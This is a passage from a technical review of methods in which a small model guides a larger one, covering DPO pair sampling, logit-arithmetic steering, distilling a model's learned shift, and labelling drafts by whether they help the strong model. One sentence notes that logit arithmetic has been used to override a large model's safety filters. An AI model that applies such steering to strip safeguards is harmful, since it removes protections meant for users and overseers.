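|---|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Best over worst | 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
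| Best of all over worst of five | 400 | 49.1 | 50.2 |

The new rule clearly prevents the decline. But it took 80 times as much sampling as taking five responses, for a gain of 0.9 points on the adjusted measure.

The explanation for the rule is also a little weak. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five responses as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, as they assume, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 about 2.7. The exact position may matter less than avoiding the most extreme responses, some of which are probably garbled or off-topic and would teach the model little about ordinary mistakes.

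Pan and colleagues also found that the chosen response is important, but the two papers differ on how much the rejected one matters. Pan and colleagues found that its quality made little difference, whereas Xiao and colleagues' model scored more than ten points lower when the rejected response was too good. Both results come from chat, where responses differ in quality by degree.

An answer checker gives no such scale. All incorrect completions count the same, so there is no worst one to select, and drawing at random already avoids the extremes. It also selects common mistakes more often than rare ones. In the cubic polynomial example, two of the strong model's three incorrect completions answer 55, so a random draw picks that answer two times in three. This suits a guide, which should learn to correct the mistakes that the strong model makes most. Rules that favour unusual failures should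 be avoided. For example, always rejecting the longest completion would mostly select solutions that reached the length limit.

### Sampling rules compared

The table shows how many pairs several rules produce for problems A to D. Each cell gives the number of Type-2 pairs, then the number of Type-1 pairs. For rules that draw at random, these numbers are averages.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total | Share from A |
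|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all pairs | 25 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 16 | 5 / 0 | 59 | 42% |
| One random pair per problem | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0 | 4 | 25% |
| At most six random pairs per problem | 6 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 0.4 / 5.6 | 5 / 0 | 23 | 26% |
| Each completion at most once | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 15 | 33% |
| Equal types over the whole set | 15 / 0 | 3.6 / 6 | 0.6 / 16 | 3 / 0 | 44 | 34% |
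| Equal types within each problem | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 14 | 0% |

Taking one pair per problem weights every problem equally and gives the widest variety of problems for a given number of pairs. It suits a project with plenty of problems, such as *Olmo 3*. The 5,772 ThinkLogit problems would yield fewer than 5,772 pairs this way, because some have no mixed pairs. That may still be enough, but most of the completions would go unused.

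A cap is a compromise that limits the influence of problems like A without discarding as much text. Using each completion at most once works much like a cap that varies by problem. It keeps all ten completions from problem A in five pairs and takes only one pair from problem D, where the strong model made a single mistake. Repeated completions mostly add emphasis at the start of training, so dropping the repeats loses little.

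Neither rule balances the two types, because both still take more from the model that is right more often. Drawing equal numbers of each type over the whole set fixes this but still gives heavy weight to problems like A. Requiring equal numbers within each problem discards A and D, although A is the kind of problem where a guide can help most.

A sensible starting point for training a guide would be to use each completion at most once, which stops a few problems from dominating, and to set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which balances the types without discarding any pairs. No one has published a test of this combination. For a weak model that will work alone, it would make sense to take more pairs from problems like C, where the weak model usually fails and the strong model can provide a correct solution.

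Selecting pairs by quality gap does not fit into the table because it depends on how a judge rates each solution. For pairs from two different models, the choice of rating matters a great deal. When rating signal-to-noise, one of the five aspects that Lee and colleagues used, their judge deducts points for circular work and for excessive commentary on the solution process. The weak ThinkLogit model writes a lot of both, so selecting the pairs with the largest gap in signal-to-noise would favour Type-1 pairs, in which a short solution beats a long one. Training on Type-1 pairs alone seriously harmed the guide.

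Step coherence looks safer because the judge deducts points for unjustified leaps and unexplained numbers, which are also typical of solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Selecting for a large gap in step coherence could remove many of those solutions from the chosen side, whichever model wrote them. To keep the judge's style bias from changing the mix of pair types, the best pairs of each type could be selected separately.

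## Steering a larger model with the trained weak model's token scores

Once trained with DPO, the weak model adjusts the strong model's choice of every token as the strong model writes each answer. This method, called logit arithmetic, adds and subtracts the models' scores for possible next tokens.

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. To turn the scores into probabilities, it takes the exponential of each one and divides by the total, a step known as softmax. Zhang and colleagues change the strong model's scores before this step:

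$$\tilde\ell = \ell_L + \alpha\,(\ell_S - \ell_{S_0}).$$

Here $\ell_L$, $\ell_S$ and $\ell_{S_0}$ are the scores from the strong model, the weak model and the small base model, and $\alpha$ is the guidance strength, normally 1. All three models receive the problem and the text so far, and the system draws the next token using the combined scores.

The table shows one step with $\alpha=1$, for an invented vocabulary of three tokens.

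| Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Small base model | Correction | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Now" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 57.4% | 27.4% |
| "We" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 34.8% | 27.4% |
| "Wait" | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 7.8% | 45.2% |

Without guidance, the strong model would most likely write "Now". Training in long reasoning raised the small model's score for "Wait" by 2.0, and adding that increase to the strong model's score makes "Wait" the most probable token. Subtracting the small base model's scores from the trained small model's removes whatever the two have in common, including weaknesses that come from their size.

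This arithmetic is older than reasoning models. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues used it in emulated fine-tuning, which estimates the effect of fine-tuning a large model from its effect on a small one. In 2024, Liu and colleagues used it in proxy tuning, which gives a large model the effect of fine-tuning for a particular task. Others have used it to override a large model's safety filters, so it can transfer harmful changes as well as useful ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier uses mostly changed local features such as style and vocabulary, while long reasoning has to stay coherent over thousands of tokens.

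*RAST* (2025) also applies the method to reasoning, taking the correction from a small model trained with reinforcement learning. It assumes that a large base model needs only minor adjustments at certain tokens. In its example, the correction makes "instead" more probable at one point but doesn't change the model's choice of "of" at another.

### How the weak model's reward reaches the strong model

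A token's score differs from its log-probability by a constant that is the same for every token at that position. Softmax cancels this constant, so adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. If $s$ is the text so far and $v$ a possible next token, then

$$\tilde\pi(v\mid s) \propto \pi_L(v\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_S(v\mid s)}{\pi_{S_0}(v\mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues write the same relation for a whole answer $y$ to a problem $x$:

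$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_L(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_{S_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The guided model has the same form as the best model in the derivation of DPO, which was the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $r = \beta\log(\pi_S/\pi_{S_0})$ be the weak model's implicit reward, measured against the small base model. The second factor is then $e^{\alpha r/\beta}$, so the guided model is the one that would maximise this reward with the strong model as the reference and a KL penalty of $\beta/\alpha$. Guidance at strength 1 therefore approximates training the strong model on the weak model's reward, and a higher strength corresponds to a weaker penalty for moving away from the strong model.

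The algebra holds for any two small models, so it does not show that the reward measures correctness. The weak model learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and its reward favours text that resembles DeepSeek-R1's, whether or not it is correct.

DPO adds a second factor. Let $S'$ be the weak model after DPO. Its shift from the small base model splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_{S'}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{S_0}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_{S_0}(y\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_{S'}(y\mid x)}{\pi_S(y\mid x)}.$$

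The first factor comes from training in long reasoning and the second from training on the preference pairs. The implicit reward that DPO trains is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the second factor. In the earlier numerical example, DPO raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 3, so at strength 1 the second factor would multiply the chosen answer's weight by about 7 and divide the rejected answer's by about 20.

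ThinkLogit-DPO applies both parts at the same strength. Giving them different strengths would require running the original weak model as a fourth model. A strong model that already reasons at length might need only the second part.

### Where the argument is only approximate

The whole-answer formula normalises once, over all possible answers, but decoding normalises at every token, so it doesn't adjust a token's probability for the text that could follow.

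For example, suppose the strong model is equally likely to write "Now" or "Wait", and the weak model's training did not change either word's probability. Training also changed nothing after "Now". After "Wait", it raised the probability of a useful next step from 20% to 80%, and the strong model takes that step 60% of the time. Training multiplied the useful step's probability by 4 and the alternative's by 0.25, so the average factor after "Wait", weighted by the strong model's probabilities, is $0.6\times4 + 0.4\times0.25 = 2.5$. The whole-answer formula would choose "Wait" with probability $2.5/3.5$, or 71%. Token-by-token decoding leaves it at 50%, because training changed the weak model's probabilities only at the next token.

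The two procedures agree exactly if the strong model is identical to the small base model and $\alpha$ is 1, since both then reproduce the weak model. With a different strong model, they may not agree.

DPO scores whole answers, so the weak model can rank a pair correctly by changing probabilities late in the solution, for instance around the final answer. Those changes come too late to help if the strong model made its mistake in the first few lines.

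In practice, guidance also needs a warm-up that the theory does not predict. In the July 2025 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the strong model wrote the first 100 tokens unguided. Guidance from the first token produced long, repetitive solutions and lowered the AMC23 score from 62.2 to 50.9, a loss more than seven times the gain from DPO on the same test. In their October 2025 experiments, warm-ups of 50 to 200 tokens worked well, but with longer ones the strong model went back to short solutions.

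The effect of guidance strength is also hard to reconcile with the theory, under which half-strength guidance (0.5) should give results between those of no guidance and full guidance. On AIME 2025, the strong model scored 8.3 without guidance, 5.8 at half strength, 19.2 at full strength and 13.3 at a strength of 1.5. AMC23 showed the same pattern, with a much larger drop at half strength. Half-strength guidance may disrupt the strong model's short solutions without being strong enough to sustain long ones.

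### Results on six benchmarks

The table gives avg@8 for the weak and strong models alone and for guidance before and after DPO. It also includes s1.1-32B (1,000 examples) and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (800,000 examples), two fully fine-tuned models of the same size as the strong model. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Weak alone | Strong alone | Guided | Guided after DPO | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
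|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC23 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, level 5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

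Guidance from the weak model before its DPO training raised the strong model's average by 7.5 points, and DPO added about one more point, so the preference pairs supplied roughly 11% of the total gain. Most of the benefit came from the weak model's original training, which was already done when Zhang and colleagues downloaded it.

DPO raised scores on three of the four mathematics sets and slightly on science. The clearest gain was 3.2 points on level-5 MATH problems, about twice the resampling error under Wang's rule. That test is also the closest to the training pairs, which came from the MATH training set. But on the 262 MATH test problems from levels 4 and 5, with one answer per problem, Zhang and colleagues measured 60.7% before DPO and 61.1% after, a difference of one problem.

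The programming score fell by 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the preference pairs all being mathematical. That is plausible, but the drop is only about 1.4 times the resampling error, so it may be due to chance.

The table leaves out the DPO-trained weak model's own scores, so it is hard to tell whether DPO made the weak model a better guide or just a better problem solver. Before DPO, the guided larger model scored barely higher on AIME 2025 than the weak model alone, so even a modest improvement in the weak model's own mathematical ability could account for the gain after DPO.

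Guidance with the DPO-trained model still falls well short of full fine-tuning. It closed about half the gap between the strong model and s1.1-32B, and about a third of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported closing 77% of the gap to s1.1-32B on five benchmarks, but they used an average score of 44.5 for that model. Its five listed scores average 50.5, and using that average lowers the share to about 52%.

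### Solving a problem at least once

The benefit of DPO looks larger under pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. The table converts Zhang and colleagues' pass@8 percentages into numbers of problems solved.

| System | AIME 2024 (of 30) | AIME 2025 (of 30) | AMC23 (of 40) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 10 | 10 | 32 | 52 |
| Strong model alone | 12 | 8 | 36 | 56 |
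| Guided | 15 | 11 | 38 | 64 |
| Guided after DPO | 18 | 14 | 36 | 68 |
| s1.1-32B | 18 | 15 | 37 | 70 |

Here DPO accounted for a third of the total gain. On AIME 2024, it lowered the number of correct answers from 54 to 53 out of 240, but the correct answers covered three more problems. Perhaps DPO made the guided model's attempts more varied, but a difference this small could also be chance.

Both guided versions solved more AIME 2025 problems in four attempts than the strong model alone did in sixteen. Zhang and colleagues call this a fourfold gain in sample efficiency, but that figure is based on the number of attempts, and each guided attempt takes far longer.

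### The cost in time

Most of the time that guidance adds comes from longer answers, not from slower writing. Zhang and colleagues give the following averages.

| System | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 1,167 | 115 |
| Guided | 6,071 | 798 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5,446 | 598 |

By these figures, four guided answers take about 53 minutes, while sixteen unguided ones take 31 minutes. Guidance therefore takes longer despite needing a quarter as many attempts, at least in this prototype, which runs its three models one after another. Running them in parallel could remove most of the slowdown per token but would not shorten the answers.

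The strong model could also write almost seven unguided answers in the time it takes to write one with guidance. On AIME 2025, at least one of eight unguided attempts was correct on 26.7% of problems, while a single attempt guided by the DPO-trained model was correct 21.7% of the time. Using the extra attempts would require a way to choose among the answers, such as taking the most common one. Zhang and colleagues do not compare guidance with this approach.

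Longer answers alone do not explain the improvement. Budget forcing, which replaces the end of an answer with "Wait" so that the model keeps writing, produced answers of about 8,000 tokens. It scored 49.1 on AMC23 and 7.1 on AIME 2025, below the unguided strong model on both. The test used the instruction-tuned version of the strong model because budget forcing worked badly on the base version.

### What the guided model writes

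Guidance can produce a correct answer when both models fail alone. On the cubic polynomial problem, the guided model started to write a Python program, then broke off with "Wait", returned to algebra and reached the correct answer, 15. This example comes from guidance without DPO.

To see whether such behaviour is common, Zhang and colleagues counted words associated with trying alternatives, backtracking and checking. The strong model used few of them by itself and many more under guidance. But the lists include ordinary words such as "also", "but" and "back", and the counts are per answer, so an answer five times as long would contain more of these words even if the model reasoned no differently.

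Some of the guided model's failures occurred during long reasoning. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model correctly found that a player facing 21 tokens can win, then listed 21 among the losing positions. The error hid the repeating pattern, so the model went back to working through the positions one by one. In another problem, it lacked the key geometric idea and repeated the same derivation for more than a thousand tokens of text before guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering the guidance strength whenever the text starts to loop.

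### Other strong models and other guides

Most tests of guidance with other models used weak models that had not been trained with DPO. The published paper reports results for the DPO-trained weak model only with Qwen2.5-32B, the strong model that supplied its preference pairs. The October 2025 version also reports results with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which supplied no pairs.

| Strong model | Guide | Test | Unguided | Guided | Guided after DPO |
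|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC23 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC23 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AMC23 | 57.2 | 69.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 35.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 11.2 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 37.9 | – |

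Zhang and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-72B with the DPO-trained weak model helped more than steering it with the original weak model on both AMC23 and AIME 2025, although every gain was below five points.

On AMC23, DPO added 3.5 points when the guide steered Llama and 1.5 when it steered Qwen2.5-32B, the model that supplied its preference pairs. If DPO had mainly taught the guide to correct Qwen2.5-32B's particular mistakes, that model should have gained the most. The Llama gain is only about 1.3 times the resampling error, so the difference between the two gains may be noise. Even so, these results don't suggest that the guide works only with Qwen2.5-32B.

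Llama and Qwen divide text into different tokens, so their token scores cannot be combined directly. Zhang and colleagues matched each token with the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary, and had to do this only once. With this mapping, the original weak model also improved Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-2-32B and EXAONE-3.5-32B on the 500-problem MATH test. The largest gain was 25.9 points, for EXAONE. These tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and did not include the DPO-trained version of the weak model.

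Using a larger guide raised the score far more than DPO did. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter guide with a seven-billion-parameter one raised the AIME 2024 score from 22.5 to 35.8. Zhang and colleagues do not report the larger guide's score without the strong model. When Yang and colleagues tested the same seven-billion-parameter model for ThinkPO, it solved 17 of the 30 problems (57%) by itself. The two groups used different test settings, so the comparison is rough, but the larger guide may well do better alone than when guiding the strong model.

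The last two rows use guides trained with reinforcement learning. One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B was trained on one or two problems, depending on the version of the paper. In its row, the small base model is the original Qwen mathematics model. In the DeepScaleR row, it is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the correction contains only what reinforcement learning added. This is the closest published parallel to using the DPO factor alone with a strong model that already reasons at length. The gain of 2.9 points amounts to seven more correct answers out of 240, which is within resampling error.

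### Training the strong model on the weak model's shift

Anyone who can train the strong model can build the weak model's shift into the strong model's weights, so the small models are no longer needed when the strong model answers questions. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (ConG) transfers the effect of a weak model's training to a strong model through generated responses. It starts with a three-billion-parameter model and a copy trained with DPO on chat preferences. To generate each response, it combines the trained copy's log-probabilities with the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which favours tokens that the training made more probable. It also excludes tokens to which the trained copy assigns very low probability. ConG then trains the strong model on these responses with SFT, followed by a round of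 DPO that uses them as the chosen responses and the strong model's own as the rejected ones.

The table gives average scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on the trained weak model's ordinary responses | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Weak-to-strong preference optimisation (WSPO) | 25.6 | 18.1 |
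| ConG, SFT stage only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG, both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

WSPO, an earlier method by Zhu and colleagues, also trains the strong model on a weak model's learned shift. It made both strong models worse in these tests, but a competing paper ran them and may not have used the best settings for WSPO.

ConG's gains are large, but its weak models were weak mainly in the sense of being smaller. After DPO, the small Qwen model scored 37.8, already above the larger model's 35.2. Gains were larger when the two models were closer in size. ConG had almost no effect on mathematics. On GSM8K, Qwen went from 80.4 to 80.2 and Llama from 75.3 to 75.7.

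For reasoning, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use the shift directly as a reward. The strong model writes an answer, and two versions of a small model, from before and after reinforcement learning, score each token. Tokens that reinforcement learning made more probable in the small model earn a positive reward. A KL penalty of strength $\gamma$ keeps the strong model close to its starting point. In theory, the best strong model is

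$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_L(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

This is the whole-answer formula for logit arithmetic, with $1/\gamma$ as the guidance strength. In practice, Feng and colleagues reward each token only for its own shift, so their training ignores the shifts that follow, as token-by-token decoding does.

They also explain that no single strength suits every pair of models, because the size of the shift depends on how far reinforcement learning moved the small model. That distance depends on a penalty that nobody can recover from the two finished versions. They therefore adjust $\gamma$ during training, raising it by 1% after a step if the average reward is positive and lowering it by 1% if the average is negative, within limits of 0.5 and 2.5.

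The main experiment uses R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is also Zhang and colleagues' weak model, as the "before" model and JustRL-1.5B as the "after" model. JustRL-1.5B scored 51.3 on AIME 2024 and 37.5 on AIME 2025.

| Trained model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
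| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The last two models were already better than JustRL-1.5B. When Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to imitate JustRL-1.5B instead, its AIME 2024 score fell to about 50. The shift therefore contained something useful that the larger model did not gain by imitating the small model's complete behaviour. A second pair of small models, from a different training pipeline, also raised both AIME scores for the two models that learned from it. Each AIME has only 30 problems, but gains in all ten comparisons are hard to dismiss as chance. Training Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, not counting the small model's reinforcement learning.

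Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, train a single model to reproduce the next-token probabilities that logit arithmetic gives. They take the change in a small model's token scores after training, add it to the scores of a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, and train Qwen3-8B to match the result on text it generates. In one experiment, the small model had four billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's average score on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0 to 51.8, compared with 46.5 when it imitated the smaller model directly.

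The smaller model scored 48.8 on those competitions, so Qwen3-8B could gain a lot by copying it. Qwen3-8B also started from a low score because Yu and colleagues used it in non-thinking mode, without long reasoning. In a harder test, they took the shift from the difference between two models that had not been trained for the task. These models had 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and scored 14.9 and 1.7, respectively. Qwen3-8B still improved, from 17.0 to 23.0 in mathematics and from 57.6 to 58.8 in programming.

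None of these experiments uses a shift learned from Type-1 and Type-2 pairs. Feng and colleagues' set-up could test one directly, because their "before" model is the model to which Zhang and colleagues applied DPO. Replacing JustRL-1.5B with the DPO-trained version would show whether the pairs contain anything a larger model can learn, separately from the effects of warm-up, guidance strength and slower decoding.

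## Labelling the weak model's text by whether it helped the strong model

Logit arithmetic requires the strong model's scores for possible next tokens, which many companies that sell access to large models do not release. A weak model can still guide such a model by writing text for it to read, such as a draft answer or advice. Researchers can therefore also build preference pairs by checking whether the strong model answers better after reading the weak model's text, rather than whether that text is correct.

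### How CoWest labels a draft

CoWest, the method that Jiao and colleagues posted in April 2025, uses Llama-3-8B as the weak model. The strong model is GPT-4, or GPT-3.5 for questions about ethics. Training has six steps:

1. The weak model learns the task through ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers.
2. The strong model answers each training question alone, and an evaluator scores the answer.
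3. The weak model writes five drafts for the question, each with an explanation and an answer.
4. The strong model answers the question again after reading each draft, and the evaluator scores each new answer. The prompt tells the strong model to use the draft only if it seems helpful and correct.
5. A draft counts as chosen if the strong model's score with it is higher than its score alone. Otherwise, even if the scores are equal, the draft counts as rejected.
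6. Each chosen draft is matched with a different rejected draft for the same question, and the weak model trains on these pairs with DPO for one pass.

The evaluator is the same model as the strong model. It compares each answer with the answer key on a scale from 1 (major errors) to 10 (an exact match with a reasonable explanation). If $E$ is the score, the label depends on the sign of

$$\Delta = E(\text{answer with the draft}) - E(\text{answer alone}).$$

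Five drafts give at most two pairs, because each draft can appear in only one pair. Labelling the drafts takes six answers from the strong model and six evaluations.

One medical question was which bacterium is associated with subdural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the brain. GPT-4 alone incorrectly answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae* and scored 3. Given a draft that named *Haemophilus influenzae*, it answered correctly and scored 6. Given another draft that repeated its original mistake, it kept its wrong answer and scored 1. The first draft is therefore the chosen response in the preference pair, and the second is the rejected one.

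The scores in this example are noisy, since the two wrong answers name the same bacterium but score 3 and 1. If these two scores had been swapped, the draft with the wrong answer would have counted as helpful.

The strong model's answers also vary by chance. Suppose it gets a question right half the time whatever draft it reads, and the evaluator scores only right or wrong. When it fails without a draft, each of the five drafts has an even chance of counting as helpful, which gives 1.56 pairs on average. Over all questions, the average is 0.78 pairs per question, all labelled by chance.

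### When a wrong draft helps

ThinkLogit-DPO labels each completion by its own final answer. Labelling a draft by its effect on the strong model can give a different label, as these invented drafts for the cubic polynomial problem show. The correct answer is 15.

| Draft | Strong model alone | Strong model with the draft | Label by the draft's answer | Label by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, but a slip in the last line gives 25 | 55 | 15 | Rejected | Chosen |
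| "15", with no working | 55 | 55 | Chosen | Rejected |
| Full correct solution | 55 | 15 | Chosen | Chosen |
| Full correct solution | 15 | 15 | Chosen | Rejected |

The first draft contains the idea the strong model was missing, that $x^2-5x$ is zero at both 0 and 5, so the strong model can then redo the arithmetic. The second draft is correct but contains nothing that would lead the strong model to change its answer.

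The last row shows a weakness of CoWest's rule. When the strong model gets the top score without a draft, no draft can raise it, so every draft counts as rejected and the question supplies no pairs. The weak model gets no training on questions where the main risk is that a bad draft will spoil a perfect answer. In this respect, CoWest resembles training a ThinkLogit guide only on Type-2 pairs. A simple remedy would be to add pairs from these questions, ranking harmless drafts above harmful ones.

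### Results on three tasks

Jiao and colleagues tested CoWest on questions about hypothetical situations, medical exam questions and judgements of how safe a conversation is. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the first task and accuracy for the others.

| Method | Counterfactuals | Medicine | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.6 | 59.5 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 69.7 | 73.1 | 64.3 |
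| GPT-4 | 49.4 | 65.9 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 57.4 | 71.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4 revising its own answers | 61.5 | 73.0 | 38.2 |
| FLARE (document retrieval) | 62.1 | 72.4 | 55.3 |
| RLWF | 70.5 | 72.0 | 64.9 |
| RLAIF | 71.7 | 71.9 | 62.7 |
| SuperICL | 68.9 | 73.6 | 66.2 |
| CoWest | 75.9 | 75.1 | 68.3 |

SuperICL gives the large model a small model's prediction and confidence. RLWF and RLAIF train the weak model on another model's preferences but do not test whether the weak model's text helps the strong model. CoWest beats the next-best method by 4.2, 1.5 and 2.2 points, and each lead is at least twice the resampling error under Wang's rule.

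As in ThinkLogit, the small model was more accurate than the large one. After fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B did better than GPT-4 on all three tasks, so GPT-4 could gain a lot by copying its answers. Copying the fine-tuned model cannot explain the whole result, because CoWest beats that model by 2 to 6 points. But Jiao and colleagues do not report how well the weak model does alone after DPO, so some of the remaining gain may come from better drafts that the strong model copied.

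Jiao and colleagues also compared CoWest with and without preference training and report that the training helped on all three tasks. They call the benefit obvious but give no numbers for it in the text. Drafts with written reasoning worked better than bare answers or background knowledge, although the format mattered less in medicine.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the labelling rule. A direct test would give the strong model drafts from two weak models, one trained on pairs labelled by the draft's own answer and the other on pairs labelled by the draft's effect on the strong model's answer. The RLAIF comparison comes closest, but Jiao and colleagues ran RLAIF without the collaboration that CoWest uses, so the labels may explain little of its lower scores.

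### Does training eliminate harmful drafts?

Jiao and colleagues argue that, at the optimum of the DPO loss, the weak model gives zero probability to any draft that doesn't improve on the score the strong model gets alone. Their argument assumes that this score is the same every time the strong model answers a given question. It also assumes that each draft is either always helpful or always unhelpful, so no draft is both chosen and rejected.

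The second assumption fails when the strong model's answers vary. Suppose that draft $y$ helps with probability $h(y)$. Helpful drafts then appear in proportion to $\pi_w(y)h(y)$, where $\pi_w$ is the weak model before DPO, and unhelpful ones in proportion to $\pi_w(y)(1-h(y))$. Putting these into Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_w(y\mid x)\left(\frac{h(y)}{1-h(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

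Only a draft that never helps gets zero probability, but the preference for better drafts can still be very strong. Suppose the weak model was equally likely to write either of two drafts before training, one that helps 60% of the time and one that helps 40% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum makes the first about 3,300 times as likely as the second.

The claim also fails when the strong model already answers perfectly. No draft can improve on that answer, so every draft would need zero probability, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one.

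Even where the theorem applies, CoWest will not get near that optimum, because it trains for only one pass on at most two pairs per question.

### Matryoshka and transfer to other strong models

Jiao and colleagues also tried Llama-3-70B and Llama-2-70B as strong models, along with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did best on counterfactual questions and GPT-3.5 on ethics. They do not say whether they retrained the weak model for each strong model, so these results cannot show whether the weak model's guidance also works for a strong model that was not used to train it.

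*Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), later renamed *Matryoshka Pilot*, tested this kind of labelling earlier. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write guidance for a strong model, such as a list of subproblems, a plan or a summary of a user's history. Guidance counted as good if the strong model's final answer was correct and bad if not. The weak model then trained with DPO on pairs of good and bad guidance, in some cases for several rounds with new samples each time.

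This rule does not compare the result with the strong model's result alone. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, it gives the same labels as CoWest on questions the strong model fails alone. But it can also supply pairs from questions the strong model gets right alone, which teach the weak model to avoid guidance that turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

Preference training helped most with planning. On 134 household tasks in a simulated environment, GPT-3.5 completed 109 with guidance from the original small model and 128 with guidance from the preference-trained one. The table shows results for mathematics and for choosing film tags that suit a particular user, including results with strong models that were not used in training.

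| Task | Strong model | Used in training? | Accuracy before preference training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | Yes | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o mini | No | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| GSM-Hard | GPT-3.5 | Yes | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| GSM-Hard | GPT-4o mini | No | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Film tags | GPT-4o mini | Yes | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| Film tags | GPT-3.5 | No | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| Film tags | Gemini 1.5 Flash | No | 50.5 | 50.4 |

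In these tests, preference training the small model made almost no difference to how much it helped strong models that were not used in training. Li and colleagues describe the small model as a plug-in that works with other strong models. Its guidance did help those models, but most of that help was already there before preference training.

On some other tasks, the benefit of preference training did carry over to strong models that were not used in training. In predicting a user's product ratings, the average error of GPT-4o mini, the strong model used in training, fell from 0.31 to 0.28. The error fell further for the two other models, from 0.33 to 0.29 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.37 to 0.30 for Gemini. A good summary of a user's ratings may be useful to any model that reads it.

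### Learning from the strong model's score without pairs

More recent work mostly replaces DPO with reinforcement learning, which rewards the weak model directly for the strong model's result. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train small Advisor Models to write advice for each problem. In a variant for harder tasks, the strong model attempts the problem, the advisor comments on the attempt, and the strong model revises its answer.

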